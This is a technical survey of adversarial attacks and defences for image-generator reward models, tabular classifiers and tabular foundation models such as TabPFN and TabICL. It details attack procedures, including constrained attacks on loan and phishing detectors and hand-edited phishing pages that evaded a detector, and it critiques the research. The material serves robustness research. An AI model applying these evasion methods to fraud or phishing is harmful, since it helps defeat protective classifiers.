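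An external classifier is still useful when the diffusion model hasn't learned the desired property. Kawar and colleagues point out that a user can add new classes by training another classifier, without retraining the generator. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) use a robust classifier to correct a generator's errors. They run a flow matching model backwards from real pictures, which gives intermediate images from which the model should be able to recover those pictures. A classifier learns to distinguish these intermediate images from those of normal generation, and its gradient moves the images in normal generation towards the ones obtained from real pictures. They use adversarial training to keep that gradient stable and meaningful, and report better pictures on CIFAR-10 and 64×64 ImageNet with little extra computation.

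The same problem is more common today with reward models, networks that predict which pictures people will like. Developers fine-tune diffusion models to score highly on them, and the score can rise while the pictures get worse, which is called reward hacking. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat this as an adversarial attack on the reward model and cite the work on robust classifier guidance. They consider adversarially training a reward model impractical because it would need a very capable model and a lot of labelled data. Instead, they leave the reward model $r$ unchanged and train the generator on the lowest reward near each picture:

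$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r\big(x_0(\theta)+\delta,\,c\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_0(\theta)$ is the picture that a generator with weights $\theta$ produces for the prompt $c$. A picture that scores well only because of a fragile pattern loses its reward when $\delta$ disturbs that pattern. A single gradient step approximates the minimum, and the full method also perturbs the generator's weights. Kim and Sim report that the method improves several reward scores together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised the targeted score and lowered others.

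While fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, they also tracked how sharply the reward changed around the generated pictures. Greater sharpness correlated with lower scores from two other reward models (−0.80 and −0.67). Since these measurements come from training, the correlations could partly reflect two trends that happened to coincide. The other reward models may also share weaknesses with the one being optimised.

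Better gradients can't prevent all reward hacking, because some training methods use only the reward's value. *GDRO* (2026) includes a user study of versions of FLUX.1 trained to write text correctly in pictures. The highest-scoring version trained with Flow-GRPO, which doesn't need the reward's gradient, won on image quality in 8% of comparisons, while the original FLUX.1 won in 33%. Raters saw no difference in text accuracy in 83% of cases, so the higher score brought little visible benefit.

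Another remedy is to keep the pictures close to what the original model would produce. *MIRA* (2025) adds this constraint to a method that searches for starting noise that leads to a high reward, without changing the model's weights. The constraint is similar to an attacker's perturbation budget, but it limits how far the output can move from the model's usual distribution instead of how far each pixel can change. In a human study, raters preferred MIRA's pictures to those of an earlier noise-search method in 80% of comparisons.

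## Credit, phishing and hospital records: attacks on tabular classifiers

Banks, hospitals and security companies often use classifiers that read rows of a table. A classifier might use a row to predict whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a web address leads to a phishing site or whether a patient will survive. Each row has one correct label, so robust accuracy is easier to define here than for an image generator. The difficulty is deciding which changes to a row an attacker could really make.

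### An instalment that doesn't add up

Suppose someone applies to borrow $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, or 1% a month. The monthly instalment follows from those numbers:

$$\text{instalment}=\frac{10{,}000\times 0.01}{1-1.01^{-36}}\approx 332.14$$

If the bank's classifier rejects the application, PGD might lower only the instalment, to $315.54, because that reduces the predicted risk. No loan with the application's other values has that instalment, and a simple check would catch the row before it reached the classifier. The applicant could get the same instalment by asking to borrow $9,500, but that would change both the loan amount and the instalment columns.

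The formula for the instalment is a domain constraint, a rule that every valid row obeys. Other rules are inequalities (a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total) or conditions (a web address that contains "http" also contains a slash). If $\Omega$ is the set of rules for a table, the attacker may only use changes in

$$\Delta(x)=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta \text{ obeys } \Omega\}$$

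Pixels have to obey a rule too, since brightness must stay between 0 and 1, but clipping takes care of that.

Columns also differ from each other in ways that pixels don't. A $500 change to a loan amount may be small, but a 500-month change to its term is unrealistic. Some columns hold categories, such as renting or owning a home, with no values in between. The attacker can't change other columns at all, such as those the lender fills in.

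No measure of distance between rows captures whether they look the same to a person. Networks usually represent a category as a list of zeros with a single 1, so switching from "rents" to "owns" changes two entries and has an $L_2$ length of 1.41, whatever the categories mean. Changing an applicant's income by a tenth of its range has a length of only 0.1 when income is scaled from 0 to 1, but a bank clerk might find that change more suspicious.

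Changing an input may also change its correct label. A phishing site is still a phishing site after its owner changes the URL, but a smaller loan may be easier to repay, so a classifier that approves it isn't clearly wrong.

### The Constrained Adaptive Attack, step by step

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combined a gradient attack with an evolutionary search. The gradient attack, CAPGD, adapts PGD to tables, and the search handles the rows on which CAPGD fails. The whole procedure has six steps:

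1. Turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys it. For a rule $a = b$ the penalty is $|a-b|$, and for $a \le b$ it is $\max(0, a-b)$. In the example, lowering only the instalment gives a penalty of 332.14 − 315.54 = 16.60. The attacker then maximises the classification loss minus all penalties:

$$\mathcal L'(x)=L(h(x),y)-\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\mathrm{penalty}(x,\omega)$$

2. Start once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, which is an $L_2$ length of 0.5.
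3. Move along the gradient of $\mathcal L'$, keep some momentum from the previous step, and bring the row back within the budget.
4. Repair the row by recomputing every column that a rule defines through other columns. If the last step lowered the loan to $9,500, the repair sets the instalment to $315.54.
5. Adapt the step size, which starts at twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, halve it if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
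6. Run the evolutionary search, MOEVA, on the rows that remain. It creates 100 altered rows in each of 100 generations and keeps those that best combine a wrong prediction, a small change and few broken rules.

An altered row counts as a success only if it fools the classifier, stays within the budget and satisfies every rule. MOEVA needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. Running CAPGD first saves time because it takes seconds and often leaves few rows for MOEVA, which is slower. The combination was up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone.

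The repair step mattered only for loans. Removing it from CAPGD raised the share of bad loans that a network called TabNet still caught under attack from 6.3% to 30.4%. This is probably because the loan data has rules that define one column exactly in terms of others, such as the instalment formula. The adaptive step size mattered more widely. Removing it raised TabNet's robust accuracy on hospital records from 10.2% to 42.3%.

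### Results by dataset and architecture

The experiments cover four tables:

- 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing, with 63 columns and 14 rules between columns.
- 1.2 million loans from the company Lending Club, of which 20% weren't repaid, with 28 columns and about ten rules.
- 91,713 intensive-care patients, with 186 columns and about 30 rules.
- 198,128 records of network traffic, less than 1% of it from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), with 756 columns and 360 rules.

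All five architectures are neural networks for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, RLN learns how strongly to regularize each weight, VIME first learns to fill in missing values, and STG learns which columns to ignore.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a public benchmark, uses the same attack and also runs it without any knowledge of the rules. The version without the rules shows roughly what a method taken from image research would achieve. Each figure in the table is the share of the critical class (phishing addresses, unrepaid loans, patients who died or botnet traffic) that the classifier still identifies.

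| Data | Attack | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | none | 93.6% | 94.4% | 92.5% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| | rule-blind | 82.5% | 90.1% | 53.3% | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| | CAPGD only | 10.9% | 12.6% | 56.3% | 72.6% | 19.3% |
| | full attack | 8.9% | 10.8% | 49.5% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| Loans | none | 69.5% | 68.3% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| | rule-blind | 69.5% | 68.3% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
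| | CAPGD only | 27.1% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 55.5% | 6.3% |
| | full attack | 7.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 0.4% |
| Patients | none | 75.5% | 77.5% | 72.3% | 77.6% | 79.7% |
| | rule-blind | 74.6% | 77.1% | 71.3% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| | CAPGD only | 48.0% | 61.8% | 51.4% | 65.1% | 10.2% |
| | full attack | 45.9% | 60.9% | 50.3% | 63.8% | 5.3% |
| Network traffic | none | 95.3% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
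| | rule-blind | 95.3% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| | CAPGD only | 95.3% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| | full attack | 95.3% | 94.0% | 40.8% | 95.3% | 0.0% |

Small changes also fool undefended tabular classifiers, but less uniformly than they fool image classifiers. Under the full attack, four of the five loan models catch fewer than 8% of bad loans, while the fifth, STG, still catches more than half. A tester who used only the attack that ignores the data's rules would have concluded that all five were perfectly robust. Weak attacks make both tabular and image classifiers look more robust than they are, but an attack on a tabular classifier can fail just because it produces impossible rows.

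The network traffic results also show why a gradient attack isn't enough. CAPGD had no effect on any of the five models, yet the search lowered TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. RLN seemed to resist both, but its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 generations of search and to zero with 1,000.

TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longest search. With a budget ten times as large, STG still caught 95.3% of botnet traffic. This robustness could be real, because the attacker can change only 432 of the table's 756 columns and can't reduce the number of connections. For an image classifier, the same result would be a sign of a broken attack, since a large enough change can turn any picture into another.

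On the loan data, the attack missed some adversarial examples. TabTransformer's measured robust accuracy was 2.2% at a budget of 1 but 7.1% at a budget of 5. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows.

TabularBench adds a fifth table, which describes 17,584 programs, some of them malware, in 24,222 columns. Under attack, all five undefended architectures still caught at least 93% of the malware. Having many inputs helps an attacker with images, but here most columns appear in each of the seven rules, which makes valid changes hard to find. A longer search might still find them, as it did for RLN on network traffic.

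### How much better than earlier attacks?

Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with two earlier gradient attacks, CPGD and LowProFool. Across all datasets and architectures, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 rows where both others failed. CPGD succeeded on only 132 rows and LowProFool on 3, all of which CAPGD also attacked successfully.

The comparison with CPGD may be too favourable. CPGD uses the same penalties but shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. With ten steps, the published schedule makes each step ten times smaller than the last. If every gradient has length one before scaling, the attack can move a row by at most 0.056 in total, about a ninth of the budget.

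CPGD also did far better in an earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023). RLN's reported accuracy under the attack on phishing addresses was 21.7% in that version and 92.8% in the later paper. On loans, it was 1.9% in the earlier version and 68.3% in the later one. Both papers describe the same schedule and number of steps, so their descriptions don't explain the difference.

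MOEVA was a much stronger competitor. It found successful changes for 953 rows where both CAPGD and BF\*, an older search method, failed. CAPGD was the only one of the three to succeed on 477 rows, and BF\* on 5. BF\* did slightly better than the full attack in one case, STG on loans (53.0% against 53.6%), but it was often very slow. It took almost three hours to attack TabNet on the hospital records, compared with 25 seconds for the full attack.

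### Tree ensembles

Many tabular classifiers aren't neural networks. XGBoost, for example, builds many small decision trees and adds up their scores. In TabularBench, it had a higher AUC than all five neural networks on four of the five tables, though the margins were small, at most 0.013. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive row above a random negative one.

PGD doesn't work on tree models because they have no useful gradient to follow. Suppose one tree adds to the risk score when a loan exceeds $9,600. Lowering a $10,000 loan by a dollar doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, but lowering it to $9,500 crosses the threshold and reduces the score. As with gradient masking, the lack of a useful gradient doesn't make the model robust.

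An attacker can use a search such as MOEVA, which works on trees because it needs only output probabilities. An attacker who has the trees themselves can find the smallest successful change by solving an integer program, because the score changes only at a finite number of thresholds. The program's variables record which side of each threshold a column's value is on, and linear domain constraints can be added directly. If the solver finishes, it gives the exact worst case, which PGD never guarantees, but the computation can become impractical for large ensembles.

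Simonetto and colleagues used XGBoost only to compare clean performance and didn't attack it. Their robustness results therefore leave out the type of model that did best on most of their tables.

### Adversarial training and synthetic rows

Simonetto and colleagues used PGD for adversarial training and didn't require the perturbed rows to obey the rules. In the 2023 version, they used a training budget of 4/255, a number taken from image research. The next table compares ordinary training (first figure) with adversarial training (second figure). Overall accuracy is measured on both classes without an attack.

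| Architecture | Web addresses: overall accuracy | Phishing caught under attack | Loans: overall accuracy | Bad loans caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 94.0% → 93.1% | 8.9% → 56.7% | 63.3% → 59.0% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| RLN | 94.5% → 93.3% | 10.8% → 56.2% | 64.1% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| VIME | 92.8% → 92.5% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 64.5% → 65.1% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| STG | 92.0% → 86.2% | 58.0% → 90.0% | 64.6% → 78.8% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
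| TabNet | 94.6% → 70.0% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 65.6% → 79.9% | 0.4% → 0.0% |

Adversarial training worked well for TabTransformer and RLN, with a moderate loss of accuracy. RLN went from catching no bad loans under attack to catching 63%, and lost 1.3 points of overall accuracy. On web addresses, the first three architectures lost between 0.3 and 1.2 points, much less than the average loss of 7.6 points for robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. It seems the training rows don't have to be valid to be useful, though more than 40% of phishing addresses still got past TabTransformer and RLN.

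TabNet's gain on phishing is mostly illusory, because it caught nearly every phishing address but also flagged about 59% of legitimate ones. On unattacked hospital records, the adversarially trained TabNet caught 98.4% of deaths by predicting death for almost everyone, and its overall accuracy was 10.4%. On loans, it instead approved every application, which is correct 80% of the time because most borrowers repay. Robust accuracy on one class is therefore meaningless without the error rate on the other.

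These models may still be able to tell the classes apart. After adversarial training, TabNet's AUC on web addresses was still 0.947, so it ranked suspicious addresses well, but its classification threshold was in the wrong place. Moving the threshold would restore some of its overall accuracy but lower its robust accuracy.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding synthetic rows to the training data. Five of their methods were generative models, and a sixth, Cutmix, combined half the columns of one row with half the columns of another from the same class. With adversarial training, rows from the generator TVAE raised VIME's robust accuracy on loans from 10.4% to 66.1%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 62.8%. But rows from another generator, GOGGLE, lowered RLN's robust accuracy from 63.0% to 32.0%. No method was best everywhere, though Cutmix gave the best robust accuracy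 in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, more often than any of the generative models.

Clean accuracy didn't predict robust accuracy among normally trained models. The correlations were between 0.03 and 0.22, and none was statistically significant. With adversarial training they rose to between 0.70 and 1.0, which Simonetto and colleagues present as a real relationship. But clean accuracy again covers only the critical class, so a model that flags everything scores 100% with and without an attack, and one that flags nothing scores zero in both cases. The perfect correlation on network traffic almost certainly comes from such models, since the others all have nearly the same clean accuracy.

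### What the attacker knows

A fraudster usually has less information than a white-box attack assumes. In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues defined ten scenarios, ranging from full access to the model, its training data and the domain constraints to no access to any of them. The intermediate scenarios include attackers who can only query the model, and those who have to train a substitute and transfer their adversarial examples.

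The comparison of transfer attacks on loan models gives only rankings. Among the adversarially trained models, TabTransformer resisted transferred examples best, and no architecture was consistently the best substitute. Rankings don't show how often an attack succeeds, so we can't tell from them whether adversarial examples transfer between tabular models as readily as between image classifiers.

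The results from attacks that don't know the rules suggest that knowing them may matter as much to an attacker as knowing the model's weights. But an attacker with enough sample data can try to learn the rules.

### Rules from data, and a budget based on effort

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) automated this by searching the training data for combinations of values that almost never occur and turning each into a rule. For example, nearly all students in a bank's customer records are single and at most 35 years old. The system tolerates exceptions in up to 1% of cases, so one faulty record doesn't stop it from finding a useful rule.

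A good set of rules should accept real rows and reject impossible ones. To test this on the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately violated four handwritten rules and checked whether the mined rules rejected the resulting rows.

| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Real rows accepted | Broken rows rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (Valiant's algorithm) | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
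| CaFA, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| CaFA, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| CaFA, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The earlier method misses most impossible rows, so a study that relied on it could count many of them as successful attacks. The chosen set of rules is also imperfect, because about one in eight real customers breaks at least one of them.

CaFA measures the attacker's effort in two ways. The first is the largest change to any numerical column as a share of that column's range $R_i$:

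$$\max_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{R_i}\le\frac{1}{30}$$

If loans range from $1,000 to $40,000, an attacker may change the amount by up to $1,300, so a move from $10,000 to $9,500 is allowed. CaFA also tries to change few columns. After each successful run, it estimates how much each change contributed, freezes the least useful column at its original value and tries again. A logic solver then adjusts as few columns as possible so that the row satisfies the mined rules. Successful attacks changed 15% to 30% of the columns on average.

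These measures stand in for money, which is probably what an attacker cares about most. Earlier work by Kireev and colleagues priced each change by hand and counted an attack as worthwhile only if it cost less than it brought in. That is more realistic, but someone has to work out new prices for every table. CaFA's measures avoid this work, but they assume that changing any two columns by the same share of their ranges costs the same.

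On the three tables tested, Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack, CaFA, found more rows that fooled the classifier and satisfied the constraints than PGD, CPGD or MOEVA did. They also repeated a phishing experiment by Sheatsley and colleagues, who had concluded that domain constraints make models considerably more robust. Under the older kind of constraints, CaFA succeeded on 87.6% of rows, compared with 60.0% for Sheatsley and colleagues' attacks and 3.3% for PGD with no knowledge of the constraints. Constraints can only reduce an attacker's options, but much of the protection that Sheatsley and colleagues saw was due to their attacks being weaker.

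A valid row is not itself a working phishing site, so Ben-Tov and colleagues edited the code and addresses of 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the rows that the attacks had produced. With the best version of CaFA, six of the 11 pages got past the detector, and they looked the same as before. Using the mined rules worked no better than changing as few columns as possible, because the rules missed subtle relationships, such as those between the shares of different kinds of links on a page. Eleven pages are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but they show that an attack on a row of numbers can lead to a usable attack on the real object.

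## Tabular foundation models: TabPFN and TabICL under attack

XGBoost and TabNet require training a new model for every table. A tabular foundation model can classify rows from a new table without further training, using labelled rows, called the context, that the user supplies with them. The context influences every prediction, so an attacker can study it and a defender can change it.

### Learning a table without changing weights

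The best-known model of this kind is TabPFN, whose second version Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. Its pre-training uses only synthetic tables:

1. Draw a random causal graph. Each node computes its value from other nodes, using a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories, and adds some noise.
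2. Send random numbers through the graph once for each row. Use some nodes as columns and one as the label.
3. Hide the labels of some rows and train a transformer to predict them from the other rows.

After about 100 million such tables, the weights stay fixed. For a real table, TabPFN reads the context and the unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. In theory, this approximates the Bayesian prediction

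$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

where $D$ is the context and $\phi$ is a process that could have generated the table. On tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and classified better than other methods that had four hours of tuning. TabICL works similarly but compresses each row into one vector before it compares rows.

Hollmann and colleagues call TabPFN generative because it can also estimate how probable a row is and produce new ones. A model that can predict any column from others can build a row one column at a time:

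$$p(x_1,\dots,x_d\mid D)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}p(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},D)$$

They showed this on a table of German credit records. But in the attacks described here, TabPFN and TabICL are plain classifiers that output the probability of a label.

### Attacking the row to be classified

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests TabPFN and TabICL with the Constrained Adaptive Attack. The attacker can read the weights and the context but can change only the row to be classified, within a perturbation budget of 0.5 and the rules of the table. The tests cover the loan, phishing and hospital tables but not the network traffic and malware tables, which have too many columns for these models.

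The context held at most 10,000 rows, about 1% of the loans available for training. Djilani and colleagues also attacked two kinds of tree ensemble, XGBoost and random forests, which the earlier benchmark had left out. The table shows the share of the critical class, such as unrepaid loans, that each model correctly identified before and after the attack.

| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Patients |
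|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

(In their introduction, Djilani and colleagues give 8.5% for TabPFNv2 on loans, but their results table has 9.0%.)

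They conclude that the foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised ones. STG is clearly more robust, but it is the exception, as it was on loans in the earlier benchmark. Of the nine models tested, the two foundation models ranked fourth and fifth on loans and web addresses, and sixth and seventh on patients.

The metric also puts the foundation models at a disadvantage on loans. Before the attack, TabPFNv2 scores lower than XGBoost because it flags fewer loans as bad, although the two distinguish the classes about equally well. Under attack, each keeps about 15% of its original score. Lowering TabPFNv2's threshold would raise its scores both before and under attack, but would also cause more false alarms.

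The gradient attack alone again overstated robustness. TabICL still caught 82.9% of phishing web addresses after the gradient attack, the best result of any model with gradients, but only 20.2% after the evolutionary search. Even 20.2% may be too high, because the main results use 100 generations of search, and robust accuracy on web addresses more than halved when the search ran for 200 generations instead of 50.

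On the other hand, Djilani and colleagues had each model make predictions from one processed copy of the table, instead of averaging predictions from four differently processed copies as it does by default. This did not significantly change clean accuracy, but fooling a model on four copies at once could be harder.

### New weights or a new context

Djilani and colleagues tried two defences, both with a training budget of 0.3. One is adversarial fine-tuning, which updates the weights as in ordinary adversarial training. The other, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone and changes the context rows $X$ while keeping their labels $Y$:

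$$\min_{\delta^*}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L\big(h(x+\delta\mid X+\delta^*,\,Y),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the model, $\delta$ the attacker's change to the new row and $\delta^*$ the defender's change to the context. In practice, the defender follows a simple procedure:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, using the other four as context.
3. Put the attacked rows back into the context with their correct labels.
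4. Do the same for the remaining parts, and repeat for up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the original row, so the changes never exceed the budget.

The next table shows the share of critical-class examples detected under the full attack. The defences also used the full attack in training. The last three rows show specialised networks for comparison.

| Model | Defence | Loans | Web addresses | Patients |
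|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | none | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2 | new weights | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | new context | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL | none | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL | new weights | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL | new context | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |
| TabTransformer | adversarial training | 69.9% | 52.9% | 65.2% |
| RLN | adversarial training | 63.0% | 52.3% | 66.6% |
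| STG | adversarial training | 13.4% | 89.8% | 45.1% |

Changing the context helped far more than fine-tuning the weights. Overall accuracy on clean data fell by only 0.1 to 2.1 points. Fine-tuning may have done little partly because the learning rate was very low (one millionth), so the result doesn't prove that fine-tuning can't help.

Two claims about results on loans in the paper's introduction are misleading. The introduction describes an improvement from 9.9% to 41.2%, but the first score is for TabICL and the second is for TabPFNv2. It also reports 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG, while the results section shows 13.4% for STG and the highest score, 69.9%, for TabTransformer.

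The best specialised network still beats both foundation models on each of these three tables, but no single network does well on every table. On a fourth table, which covers homeowners' credit, TabPFNv2 and TabICL with a new context caught 35.4% and 40.8% of the critical class under attack, compared with 24.5% for RLN and 2.4% for TabTransformer. Across all four tables, TabICL never fell below 39.6%, while every specialised network fell below 25% at least once.

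How well the defence works depends heavily on which attack produces the new rows. When Djilani and colleagues used only the gradient attack, TabPFNv2 caught 94.7% of phishing addresses under that same attack but 25.9% under the full attack, hardly better than with no defence. They also prove that the procedure converges, but the proof assumes most of what a defender would want to know, that each replacement lowers the loss under attack on average.

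The defence also makes a model that needs no training less convenient to use. Even with the gradient attack, which takes less compute, preparing a context for TabPFNv2 took about two hours for the loans and more than five and a half for the hospital records.

### Why changing the context works

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found a simple rule that comes close to reproducing TabPFNv2's predictions. In one late layer, the row to be classified places most of its attention on a few context rows, and the prediction is roughly a vote among their labels:

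$$\hat p(c\mid x)\approx\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\mathbb 1[y_i=c]$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the attention on context row $i$ and $y_i$ is that row's label. Over 49 tables, the vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. When Biloš and colleagues spread the attention in that layer evenly over all context rows, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common class.

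This suggests why the defence works, although Biloš and colleagues didn't study why. Suppose an attacker alters a bad loan until 70% of its attention falls on repaid loans and 30% on unrepaid ones, so the vote is "repaid". The defender then replaces some unrepaid loans in the context with attacked versions that lie close to the altered loan. If these receive half of the attention and the rest splits as before, the unrepaid share rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%, which corrects the vote. TabPFN can use such examples directly from its context, whereas an ordinary network has to store them in its weights through training.

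TabICL seems to follow a different rule. Biloš and colleagues found that its second version behaves as if it averaged the internal vectors of the context rows in each class and chose the class with the nearest average. Adding attacked rows to the context would then help by moving these averages. Both rules are approximations, and an attacker can still look for inputs that the added rows don't cover.

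### Transfer between foundation models, trees and networks

Djilani and colleagues tested transfer attacks from each of their nine models to every other. The table shows some of the results, with the score on loan data first and the score on patient data second. Where the source and target are the same model, the attack is direct.

| Rows made on | Tested on STG | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
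|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 66% / 78% | 65% / 49% | 68% / 80% | 60% / 71% | 60% / 76% |
| VIME | 62% / 72% | 7% / 43% | 10% / 67% | 10% / 58% | 9% / 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% / 77% | 39% / 34% | 10% / 36% | 29% / 50% | 30% / 59% |
| TabPFNv2 | 65% / 77% | 31% / 29% | 33% / 57% | 9% / 31% | 23% / 61% |
| TabICL | 65% / 75% | 35% / 28% | 37% / 57% | 26% / 46% | 10% / 31% |

On the loan data, adversarial rows crafted against VIME, a specialised neural network, harmed both foundation models about as much as a direct attack did. The same rows cut the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under direct attack. The forest therefore seemed robust largely because the direct attack on it was weak. That attack was an evolutionary search that had to work without gradients, while VIME's gradients led to changes that also fool the forest. A transfer attack similarly showed that the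 robustness of an image classifier with masked gradients had been overestimated.

In the other direction, foundation models were the best sources for attacking XGBoost on the hospital records, but not on the other two tables. Adversarial rows made on them hardly affected STG on loans or patients. Attacks didn't transfer especially well between the two foundation models either. Tabular adversarial examples can transfer between very different kinds of model, but the success rate depends so much on the pair of models and the table that a single failed transfer is weak evidence that a model is safe.

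Knowing the context can matter as much as knowing the weights. An attacker who ran TabPFNv2 with the bank's exact context lowered the model's score on loans to 9.2%. The score was 32.6% when the attacker used a different sample of 10,000 loans from the same data, and 46.0% with a tenth of the bank's context. On the hospital records, a tenth of the context worked almost as well as the exact context (36.9%, compared with 30.8%). Keeping the context secret may therefore help, but a bank can't rely on it.

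### Corrupted context and transformed columns

Djilani and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the context. Biloš and colleagues corrupted the context or transformed the columns, and compared TabPFNv2 with an XGBoost model trained on the same altered data. The table gives average accuracy over 49 datasets.

| Change | TabPFNv2 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| add random rows | 84.5% | 82.1% |
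| flip labels of the rows closest to all others | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| add a mislabelled row at the centre of a class | 85.5% | 82.7% |
| flip labels near the boundary between classes | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| take cube roots of the values | 84.8% | 82.8% |
| apply a smooth exponential curve | 81.0% | 79.6% |
| replace values by their rank in the column | 75.6% | 73.7% |
| shrink the main directions of variation, enlarge the rest | 79.6% | 75.8% |

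TabPFNv2 stayed ahead of XGBoost under all eight changes, though for ranks the difference could be chance. Much of this lead existed before any change was made. TabPFNv2 lost slightly more accuracy than XGBoost under five of the eight changes, so it is better described as more accurate than as more robust.

The rank result is also hard to interpret. Biloš and colleagues attribute it to the loss of distances between values, but a decision tree uses only the order of values, which ranks preserve. Cube roots also preserve order, and taking them left XGBoost's accuracy unchanged. The nine-point drop with ranks suggests that the context and the new rows ended up on different scales, perhaps because the ranks were computed separately for each.

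These results are compatible with those of Djilani and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Biloš and colleagues applied the same recipes to every model and averaged accuracy over all rows. Djilani and colleagues searched for the most damaging change to each row and counted only the critical class. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, just as image classifiers do well with random noise and badly with optimised noise. XGBoost, the comparison model, also did badly under the optimised attack.

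The same caution applies to tests with random errors. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) flipped up to 35% of the context labels at random in a synthetic table of 6,000 rows, and TabPFN ranked new rows about as well as before. Random errors tend to cancel out. A majority vote among 101 similar rows, each with a 35% chance of a wrong label, is still right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who chose which 35% to flip could put all the errors around the rows that matter and reverse the vote there.

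Biloš and colleagues ran one optimised attack on the context, using PGD to move context rows only in directions that a linear model ignores. It lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy by 4.7 points on average. Restricting the directions is useful for studying how the model works, but a real attacker wouldn't have to do so. Djilani and colleagues cite work by Anwar and colleagues in which changing a single context example could make a very simple transformer give any chosen answer. That attack didn't transfer easily to larger transformers, but gradient-based versions worked on them.

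### Generators of synthetic tables

TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, and older generators such as CTGAN and TVAE produce whole synthetic rows. They are closer to image generators than TabPFN's classifier is, but few studies have tested their robustness. Research on adversarial examples mostly uses them to add training rows, as in *TabularBench*, or to attack other models, as in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024).

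One reason may be that a table generator often has no prompt or uploaded picture for an outsider to perturb. It starts from random noise and perhaps a requested class. An attack through the training data is more realistic. Someone who can plant records in a hospital's database might be able to distort the synthetic patient records that the hospital later shares with researchers. A test of this attack would have to check whether the generated rows still obey the table's rules, and whether a classifier trained on them still works on real patients.

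TabPFN could be easier to attack when it generates rows, because it takes its examples from the context each time, so an attacker who changed the context could alter the output without retraining the model. Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN's robustness by adding outliers and uninformative columns, but they measured only its predictions, not the rows it generates.
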